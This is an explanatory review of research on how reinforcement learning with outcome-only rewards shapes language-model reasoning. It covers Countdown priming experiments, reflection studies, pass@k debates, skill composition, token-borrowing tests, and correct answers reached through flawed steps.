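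Base models also differ greatly in how much they reflect. Gandhi and colleagues counted the four behaviors in three of them and found that Qwen-2.5-3B, an Alibaba model with 3 billion parameters, showed all four far more often than Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times its size. The larger Llama used the behaviors more overall than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Pretraining data is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on questions joined to their answers, because the models readily answer questions even without a prompt telling them to.

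### The Countdown experiment

Gandhi and colleagues wanted to know whether this difference between base models affects what they gain from reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires a search through many combinations but very little mathematical knowledge.

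"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compares Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B after training both with PPO on the number game Countdown. Training ran for 250 steps, with four rollouts per problem and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. A correct answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%. Verification and backtracking became more frequent in Qwen as its accuracy rose, but Llama showed little of either throughout.

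The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the behaviors caused the gap. The researchers therefore primed Llama, meaning that they added the behaviors before reinforcement learning. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown games using only specified behaviors. One set of solutions used backtracking alone, three combined it with one other behavior, and one used all four behaviors. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 solutions from one of these sets, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

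| Preparation of Llama-3.2-3B | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty chains of thought | About 30 to 35% |
| Chains of placeholder tokens, matched in length to the set with all four behaviors | About 30 to 35% |
| Correct solutions with all four behaviors | Similar to Qwen |
| Wrong solutions with all four behaviors | Same as with correct solutions |
| Web text rich in the behaviors | Similar to Qwen |
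| Web text with few of the behaviors | Limited improvement |

The placeholder tokens tested whether Llama simply needed longer responses. They didn't help, so length alone isn't enough. However, fine-tuning on meaningless text could also have made the model worse at using its chain of thought. Ordinary solutions without the four behaviors would have been a fairer comparison.

The most surprising result is that priming with wrong solutions worked as well as priming with correct ones. The formula suggests that priming only has to make a behavior common enough to appear in many rollouts. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own solutions and is rewarded for those that succeed, so it matters little whether the original examples ended correctly. A wrong Countdown solution can also contain plenty of sound work, such as trying a combination, calculating the result and rejecting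 it.

The last two rows of the table come from a test of whether the priming examples have to involve Countdown. The researchers had Qwen-2.5-32B label 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text, OpenWebMath and FineMath. Backtracking and verification were rare in both. They then selected one set of OpenWebMath documents with the behaviors and one without, and had the same Qwen model rewrite each document as a question, a thought process and an answer. Each resulting dataset contained 8.3 million tokens. Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the dataset with the behaviors, but much less after further pretraining on the one without them.

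This control is better than the placeholder tokens because both datasets contain coherent mathematics in the same format. But the datasets may differ in more than the behaviors. The researchers told the rewriting model to include the behaviors in the first dataset and gave no such instruction for the second. Documents that naturally contain backtracking may also cover harder problems.

### Why training kept some behaviors and dropped others

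When the priming solutions contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent and subgoal setting and backward chaining less frequent. But when the solutions paired subgoal setting or backward chaining with backtracking alone, the paired behavior survived training.

This makes sense if the reward strengthens a behavior according to how much better it works than the model's alternatives. Suppose that after a failed attempt, the model sets a subgoal half the time and tries another combination the other half. Setting a subgoal leads to success 50% of the time. If the model verifies its attempts, trying another combination might succeed 60% of the time. The average is then 55%, so setting a subgoal is 5 points worse than average and training weakens it. If the model doesn't verify its attempts, trying another combination might succeed only 40%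 of the time. The average is then 45%, so training strengthens setting subgoals, even though it still leads to success 50% of the time.

Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure success rates after each behavior, so this explanation is untested. Subgoals may also have survived because they often occurred alongside backtracking and shared the credit for it, much as "Wait" can get credit for the check that follows. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by stopping rollouts just before the model sets a subgoal, sampling continuations with and without one, and comparing their success rates.

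Late in training, Qwen changed again. It stopped commenting on its attempts, as in "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", and just wrote one combination after another until it found one that worked. The same explanation applies. Once the model can tell from the number alone that an attempt has failed, the comment no longer improves its chances. It may reduce them, because responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. If an attempt takes 25 tokens with a comment and 15 without, the model can make about 40 attempts with comments or 68 without.

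After this change, Qwen still had to recognize the right answer in order to stop, so it was presumably still comparing each result with the target inside the network. Counts of written behaviors can miss such checks, so a language model that labels text would record the change as a decline in verification.

Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, deliberately produced a similar change in a model with 30 billion parameters. They trained one copy for 145 steps to judge whether finished solutions were correct, then for 105 steps to solve problems. A second copy spent all 250 steps solving problems. The first copy averaged 79.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 76.1% for the second, and its responses were 42% shorter and used fewer words such as "but" and "wait". For both copies, the reward for solving problems depended only on the final answer, so outcome-only reward doesn't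 always favor visible backtracking, which is less useful to a model that rejects bad approaches before writing them down.

Duo and colleagues blame outcome-only reward for the long trial and error found in many reasoning models, but their own results give this limited support. Their model had already learned from worked chains of thought, and its responses on the mathematics benchmarks averaged 22,600 tokens before reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on final answers raised the average only to 23,400.

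### Does the base model need to show the behavior first?

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the initial model must already have certain behaviors to make good use of longer chains of thought. Priming Llama with these behaviors was enough for it to catch up with Qwen on Countdown, but this doesn't show that the behaviors are necessary. Without them, Llama still rose from a much lower score to about 30%, so at least some improvement did not require them.

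The best evidence that checking and backtracking are necessary for the larger gains comes from Qwen. After fine-tuning on empty chains of thought, the model stopped doing either and performed worse. But the fine-tuning could also have damaged other parts of its reasoning.

Rare behavior grows slowly, so the experiment's 250 steps may also have been too few to show it. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, "wait" remained almost absent for thousands of steps. Llama might have learned to backtrack in a much longer run, although the formula doesn't guarantee that this would happen in a practical amount of time.

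Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviors that appear in successful rollouts. This is nearly right, because penalizing failed rollouts barely raises the probability of very rare alternatives. How common a behavior must be at the start to be amplified depends on the length of the training run.

Countdown is also unusually well suited to checking and backtracking, because a good strategy is to try a combination, compare the result with the target and try again. On other tasks, a base model may lack something other than these behaviors. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems and averaged each version's accuracy over five benchmarks.

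| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Further pretraining on FineMath | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Further pretraining on questions and answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

Here, pretraining on mathematical text greatly increased the gain from reinforcement learning, although the researchers hadn't selected the text for examples of reflection. Mathematical knowledge and familiarity with the question format may explain the larger gain. The added text could also have contained some checking and backtracking, so the result doesn't contradict Gandhi and colleagues, but it offers another explanation for why some models improve more than others.

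*Learning When to Look* (2025) extends the idea to mathematics problems with images. Before reinforcement learning, its model went through two stages of training meant to instill the behaviors. The final model showed all four much more often than a comparison model trained without those stages, and it performed better on visual benchmarks. Unlike in Countdown, subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted through reinforcement learning. The added stages changed more than how often the behaviors appeared, so the experiment doesn't show which change improved performance.

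### Whether reflection changes the answer

A model can check its work often without correcting many mistakes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They used a language model to find every point where a rollout stated a possible final answer. People reviewed a sample of these points and found that 94% were correctly identified. The paper defined reflection as the text between one such answer and the next.

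More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models and tests, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a correction would have been more useful.

In one respect, these percentages understate the value of checking, because they include cases where the first answer was already right and reflection could not improve it. On the easier tests, most first answers were right. A better measure is how often the next answer after a wrong one is correct. Kang and colleagues found that this rate was only about 4 to 6% for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that they had fine-tuned on another model's chains of thought.

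They also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, to see where the gains came from.

| Model size | Gain from better first answers | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +7.7 points | +0.1 points |
| 32 billion parameters | +4.6 points | +0.3 points |

Training made the models better at getting the answer right the first time but barely improved their ability to correct a wrong answer later. This need not conflict with the Countdown results, where backtracking was important, because Kang and colleagues count as reflection only what comes after the first complete answer. When Qwen rejects 8 × 35 as too high and tries another combination, it hasn't yet given an answer, so the rejection would count as part of the first attempt. Reinforcement learning may therefore have improved checking within the first attempt, which this experiment couldn't detect.

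Reflection after the first answer does little, but it survives training because its small chance of correcting an error gives it a slight advantage, and an outcome-only reward doesn't penalize the extra tokens. To find out how much accuracy depended on it, Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached its first answer. This reduced token use by 30%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The later text had therefore been preventing at most about a fifth of the errors the model would otherwise have made. The true share may be lower, since the detector could sometimes have stopped the model too early.

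Fine-tuning on examples of successful correction didn't improve self-correction. Kang and colleagues built five datasets from the same problems and varied the share of solutions that corrected a wrong answer from 0% to 100%. The models trained on them were about equally accurate and equally poor at correcting themselves. In another experiment, training on solutions with more reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that repeated attempts at the same problem expose the model to different ways of solving it.

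Other studies of mathematical reasoning have also found that much reflection is ineffective. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, made after giving an answer. Only five failed answers passed after these checks, all because the model fixed their formatting. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little new information.

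Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. The model may reflect more when its work is going badly, so this result doesn't prove that reflection was useless. A fair test would start from the same unfinished solution and compare continuations with and without reflection.

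The difference between Countdown and harder mathematics may come from how easy mistakes are to recognize. In Countdown, the model only has to compare a number with the target, whereas in a competition problem it has to find a flaw in an argument it has just produced, and it may make the same mistake on the second pass.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that verification, backtracking and similar behaviors contributed little to Qwen models' success on problems they could solve only after reinforcement learning. The trained Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training problems. When the researchers told it that its solutions were wrong and asked it to revise them, it solved 7% of the problems. When they gave it a step-by-step critique written by a language model, it solved 55%. These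 results are some evidence that training on final answers had not taught the model to find its own mistakes, although it could often repair them once a critique pointed them out.

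## Selecting existing reasoning or adding new reasoning

In Kang and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning mostly improved a model's first answer. Training may have amplified good solutions that the base model already wrote occasionally, or created solutions that it could not write at all. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly over pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a base model solves as many problems as its trained version when both get hundreds of attempts, training seems to have selected among existing solutions.

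### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

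The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from the competition collection Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Nearly all the gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems but gained only about 3 points on new ones, and pass@256 fell by more than 4. With 128 problems per step, the model had by then seen each training problem about 29 times. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from reusing a small set of problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

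The early results are also better described as the base model matching the trained models than overtaking them. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same task. Models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six did on the easier MATH500 set.

Comparing which problems each model solved is more informative. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a different starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find, but that it also loses the ability to find a few of them.

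A large k also makes it more likely that a model reaches a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems they could use. The base model had at least one valid chain for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

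Checking chains of thought by hand can also miss errors. One of the two base-model responses that the paper prints as correct reasoning adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if the answer is correct and the chain of thought is valid.

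Yue and colleagues also argue from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. They sampled 16 responses from the trained model to each of two AIME problems. These responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as its own most typical responses, which suggests that the base model could easily have written them.

But a few very unlikely tokens can have little effect on an average. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 990 of them a probability of 90% and the other ten a probability of 1%. The perplexity is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 90%. Yet the base model would choose all ten unlikely tokens only once in 10^20 attempts.

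Training can reduce coverage because it rarely samples correct solutions to the hardest problems. If a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, it has a 72% chance of solving it within 256, so pass@256 usually counts the problem as solvable. But only about 4% of groups of eight rollouts will contain a correct one. In the other 96%, the problem contributes nothing to training. Updates from easier problems still change the same parameters, and nothing in them keeps the rare solution from becoming less likely.

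### Longer training

*ProRL* (2025) disputes the conclusion, arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also found no narrowing over a longer run. They tested saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Between steps 200 and 2,600, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%.

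The pass@256 figures come from 128 problems, so the rise amounts to about three problems, which is weak evidence of a new ability. GSM8K is also so easy for this model that it left little room for one. Bangera and Gupta favor selection and take the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge. Their comparison can't prove this, because the earliest version they compared had already been trained for 200 steps.

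### Combining skills

Made-up tasks allow a cleaner test, because the researchers decide which skills the model has before reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform strings of letters, such as one that removes repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names like "func_16", and later prompts gave only the names, so the model had to remember what each function did. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for predicting the final string.

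The result depended on the training problems. When each problem used a single function, accuracy on three nested functions stayed near zero. When the problems nested two functions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the test functions had not appeared in reinforcement learning. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems never raised its accuracy on three nested functions above 2.6%. This method may have failed because it learns nothing from wrong rollouts, but it also collects new rollouts much less often.

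The chains of thought also changed. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the responses to three-function problems ignored the nesting, often analyzing only one function. After training on two-function problems, no responses ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function. A language model sorted the responses into these categories.

On problems with five nested functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had seen the lead shrink with more attempts, and it did shrink here on problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed new skills because they tested models on problems that the base model could already solve.

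The growing lead shows that training brought problems within practical reach, but it doesn't rule out amplification. Suppose a model handles each of five nested functions correctly 10% of the time, and training raises this to 50%. Its chance of getting all five right in one attempt rises from 0.001% to 3.1%, and its chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 1% to nearly 100%. The trained model's lead therefore grows from about 3 points with one attempt to about 99 with 1,024, even though training only made an existing step more reliable.

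Short training problems matter in this example, as they did in Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof. The untrained model succeeds on 1% of problems with two functions, so about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success to learn from. Almost no group would contain one if the problems had five functions.

This may explain why other researchers had less success. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that knew the individual operations gained nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, but it improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. The paper describes this as in tension with the result from Yuan and colleagues, but they trained their model on the shortest possible combinations, some of which it could already solve.

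*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar pattern with four nested string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. It reached about 40% with fine-tuning on combinations, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this dependence on the starting model directly. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Qu then trained some copies on 100 or 300 worked examples of the combined problems before reinforcement learning. The table gives pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning.

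| Model | No combinations | 100 combinations | 300 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Gemma seems to have learned the combinations from nothing. When Qu checked its training problems, however, the untrained model had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. As few as six successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Mastering the separate operations did not help the other two models, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to strengthen. (The reward also required every intermediate string to be correct, so it was stricter than an outcome-only reward.)

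Qu argues that Yue's and Yuan's groups studied different situations. Training mostly raises pass@1 when the base model often finds complete solutions. When the model has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, training can also raise pass@k, as long as it finds some successes. This explanation fits the evidence better than either group's general claim, although it leaves open how rare a success can be before training misses it.

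Some evidence goes beyond toy tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. Practicing skills separately is less useful. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that needed both.

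Models also learn some combinations of skills more easily than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the Countdown number game and drew each solution as a tree of operations. Trained models could solve problems whose tree shapes were absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weak on trees that are deeper on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

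### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Counting solved problems doesn't reveal which changes in the text produce the improvement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for these changes by altering a base model's responses during generation. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. On 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025, training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

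The two models write very differently. The trained model almost always opens with "Alright, I have this problem", uses "Wait" 5.7 times per response compared with 0.3 for the other model, and writes twice as much. Any of these habits might seem to explain its higher score.

The main test runs both models side by side. At each position, both rank the possible next tokens given the text so far. If their top-ranked tokens match, the program samples from the base model as usual. If they differ, the program inserts the trained model's top-ranked token, and the base model continues from there.

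The models disagreed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions raised pass@1 to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. On the easier MATH-500 set, the same procedure recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% comes to roughly 250 borrowed tokens each, more than the "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Many probably make no difference. In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording, and only 2.6% involved openings, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re". The experiment shows that the gain comes from some of these 250 tokens, but it doesn't identify which ones.

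The borrowed tokens also complicate the argument about pass@k. Like Yue and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that the base model caught up with the trained model when both had many attempts. At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the base model with borrowed tokens 67.5%. The borrowed-token setup's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, while its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. A trained model's token choices can therefore be more useful than its own pass@k suggests, perhaps because sampling from the base model keeps the responses more varied. Each attempt takes more compute, however, since both models have to run at every token.

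### "Alright" and "Wait"

Every response with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", so the researchers tested that word by itself. They made the base model start with it and then finish alone. Pass@1 rose to 13.23%, and this increase was about 35% of the gain from training. Adding the trained model's later choices after the same opening raised it by another 5.2 points.

A single word contains hardly any mathematics, so it probably works by making the base model continue in the style of texts that begin this way, which tend to work through a problem instead of answering at once. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

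Forcing the opening also roughly measures its advantage, the quantity that drives implicit credit assignment. The base model succeeds 10.00% of the time with no forced opening and 13.23% of the time after "Alright", so the word has an advantage of 3.2 percentage points. The expected-push formula therefore predicts that outcome-only reward will make the opening more common, as long as the base model sometimes uses it and the advantage is similar on the training problems.

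"Wait" behaved very differently. The researchers wrote simple rules for inserting it into the base model's responses without consulting the trained model.

| Change to the base model | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00% |
| "Wait" in place of a section heading after a formula | 4.48% |
| "Wait" whenever it was among the five likeliest tokens | 6.25% |
| "Wait" forced after an "Alright" opening | 0.26% |
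| The trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.44% |

With the top-five rule, all 282 responses that received six or more insertions were wrong, even though the trained model uses "Wait" nearly six times per response on average. In one successful response with borrowed tokens, "Wait" came just after a total and introduced a check for double counting. A rule that inserts the word after formulas will also interrupt calculations that are going well.

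These results show that a behavior can become much more frequent during training without its frequency causing the gain. They don't show that "Wait" is useless, because the rules were crude and forcing an unlikely word into a text can do harm whatever the word means. A fairer test would keep only the trained model's own uses of "Wait", where they occurred, and compare them with the same number of uses placed elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar experiment but didn't run it.

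They tested whether the gain comes from knowing where to take the top token instead of sampling. At each disagreement after an "Alright" opening, they inserted the base model's top choice instead of the trained model's. This gave 14.74%, only 1.5 points more than the opening alone, so avoiding sampling at these positions helps much less than inserting the trained model's tokens there.

### Sharpening without training

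If training only makes a base model's most likely responses more common, the same gain should be possible without training. Power sampling attempts this by drawing each response with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to a power, which Zhang and colleagues set to four. If a model had only two possible responses, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the fourth power would change them to about 84% and 16%. Real models have far too many possible responses to list, so the program repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and tends to keep the versions to which the model assigns higher probabilities.

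Karan and Du proposed the method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) and reported MATH-500 results close to GRPO's. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method improved MATH-500 results but recovered much less of the gain.

| Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@1 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 71.10% | 10.00% | 9.58% |
| Always the likeliest token | 71.80% | 16.67% | 13.33% |
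| Power sampling | 73.45% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.37% | 23.13% | 22.92% |

On AIME, power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most likely token, and it sometimes did worse. It also made long responses more likely to fall into repetition, and the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The 8,192-token limit may explain part of this failure.

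The results are evidence against a simple version of the selection theory, in which the base model's most probable responses are also its best. Yue and colleagues claim instead that training strengthens the correct responses among those the base model can write, and these may be quite improbable. Power sampling doesn't use information about which responses are correct, so its failure on AIME doesn't contradict their claim.

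### Learning when to use a skill

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also attributes effective reinforcement learning to a minority of tokens, those with high entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 choice has 0.08 bits.

The expected-push formula gives a reason for this pattern. For the same difference in success rate, an even choice between two options gets about 25 times the push of a 99-to-1 choice. A model that has just written "17 × 2 =" is almost certain of the next token, so training can change little there. It can change much more at a point where the model might continue, check its work or try another method.

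*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that training barely changes token probabilities at most positions but changes them greatly at a few. According to Zhang and colleagues, that paper also recovered most of a trained model's accuracy by substituting that model's tokens at those few positions, so Zhang and colleagues' main result is partly a replication.

According to Bangera and Gupta, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) goes further: it identifies directions in a base model's internal activity that correspond to kinds of reasoning, and argues that later training teaches the model when to use them. On this view, a base model can already check a sum or drop a failing approach, and it improves by learning to do so at better times.

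Bangera and Gupta's measurements are compatible with this. They planted arithmetic errors in OLMo-2-1B's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well on all 13 saved versions, so training had not made the errors easier to detect. The same technique easily distinguished early versions from late ones at the final answer, so it could detect changes where they existed. But this was one small model doing simple arithmetic, and a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

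The token-replacement results partly support the timing theory. They fit the theory in that much of the gain depends on choices at particular places, and using a reflective word more often is no substitute for using it well. But most of the replacements weren't pauses or checks, and the base model's top choices at the same places recovered little of the gain. Training may also improve the model's choices of wording, numbers or the next line of a solution, which is hard to describe as learning when to use a skill.

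Token replacement also can't settle whether the reasoning was already in the base model, because the replacement tokens come from a model trained with reinforcement learning and the base model doesn't have to produce them itself. Zhang and colleagues report that the base model's confidence is a good indicator of where training will change its token choices most, but they found no way to get the right tokens at those positions without using the trained model.

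## Flawed steps that still reach the right answer

The comparisons between base and trained models counted a problem as solved whenever the final answer was right. An outcome-only reward works the same way, so it also rewards solutions that contain mistakes but reach the right answer. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a rollout a flawed positive if its final answer is correct but at least one step is logically invalid.

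*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a solution in which the base model Qwen2.5-32B reached the right answer to an AIME 2024 geometry problem through flawed steps. In the problem, the corners of a rhombus ABCD lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and its diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus, and the answer is 480.

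The model first writes that the rhombus must be a square because its diagonals are perpendicular and bisect each other, but this is true of every rhombus, and most are not squares. It then gives the diagonals a length of a and places their crossing point at (a/2, a/2), although the problem puts it at the origin. It substitutes this point into the hyperbola's equation as if it were on the curve and gets a²/20 = 24, so a² = 480.

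The two mistakes cancel. The only square that fits on this hyperbola has BD² = 960, and the misplaced point halves that to 480. This happens to be the limit that BD² approaches but never reaches as the other diagonal grows without bound.

Other flawed positives are closer to guesses. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, a model had to find the sum of an unknown set of integers. It tried the numbers from 1 to 10, found that they didn't fit the conditions, and gave their sum, 55, anyway. The correct set is 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which has the same sum. In *ContextRL* (2026), Lu, Ma and colleagues describe a model that gave the correct number of horses in a photograph, four, even though it missed one and counted one that wasn't there.

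The problem predates today's reasoning models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found that process and outcome feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, and that outcome feedback needed fewer labels. To get correct steps as well, they needed process feedback or a learned approximation of it. Their best methods reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier results. They recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete check, and process feedback for most others, such as those in education, where the steps may matter as much as the answer.

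### Why sound reasoning gains on average

Wen and colleagues argue that outcome-only reward favors sound reasoning even though it never examines a step. They divide rollouts into those with a sound chain of thought, meaning one that is logically accurate and complete, and those without. Let p be the share of sound rollouts, a their success rate, and b the success rate of the unsound ones. The overall success rate is then p × a + (1 − p) × b. In large groups, GRPO gives the two classes these average advantages, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

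sound: (1 − p)(a − b) / σ

unsound: −p(a − b) / σ

If sound chains are more likely than flawed ones to reach the right answer, the expected push is always positive for sound chains and negative for flawed ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes sound chains steadily more likely. Their result applies the expected-push formula to a whole class of rollouts instead of a single choice.

Suppose half the chains are sound, a is 0.9, and b is 0.3. The overall success rate is then 0.6, and the standard deviation is 0.49.

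| Rollout | Share of all rollouts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, correct answer | 45% | +0.82 |
| Sound, wrong answer | 5% | −1.22 |
| Unsound, correct answer | 15% | +0.82 |
| Unsound, wrong answer | 35% | −1.22 |

The average advantage is about +0.61 for sound reasoning and −0.61 for unsound reasoning. But a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning gets +0.82, the same as one reached through flawless reasoning. Training weakens unsound reasoning only because it reaches the right answer less often than sound reasoning does.

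The proof holds for any property that correlates with a higher success rate, not just logical soundness. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why responses grow longer during training.

The argument therefore depends on a being greater than b, an assumption they call logical coherence. They justify it by the strong logical habits that models pick up in pretraining, but they acknowledge that a bias from pretraining may also happen to lead to the right answer, and training could then reinforce that bias. They also note that the theorem covers only the training questions and doesn't guarantee sound reasoning on new ones.

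### A shortcut that beats the average

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem treats all unsound reasoning as a single class. On a hard question, some unsound approaches may reach the right answer much more often than others. Suppose 5% of rollouts are sound, 25% take a particular shortcut, and the rest fail in various ways. The last column gives the expected push, calculated from raw rewards as in the earlier examples.

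| Kind of reasoning | Share | Success rate | Average advantage | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 90% | +2.25 | +0.038 |
| Shortcut | 25% | 30% | +0.49 | +0.042 |
| Other | 70% | 2% | −0.33 | −0.080 |

The overall success rate is 13.4%. Unsound rollouts as a whole succeed about 9% of the time, far less than sound ones, so the theorem applies and their total share declines. But the shortcut succeeds more often than the average rollout, so training strengthens it. At first, training strengthens it slightly more than sound reasoning because it is five times as common.

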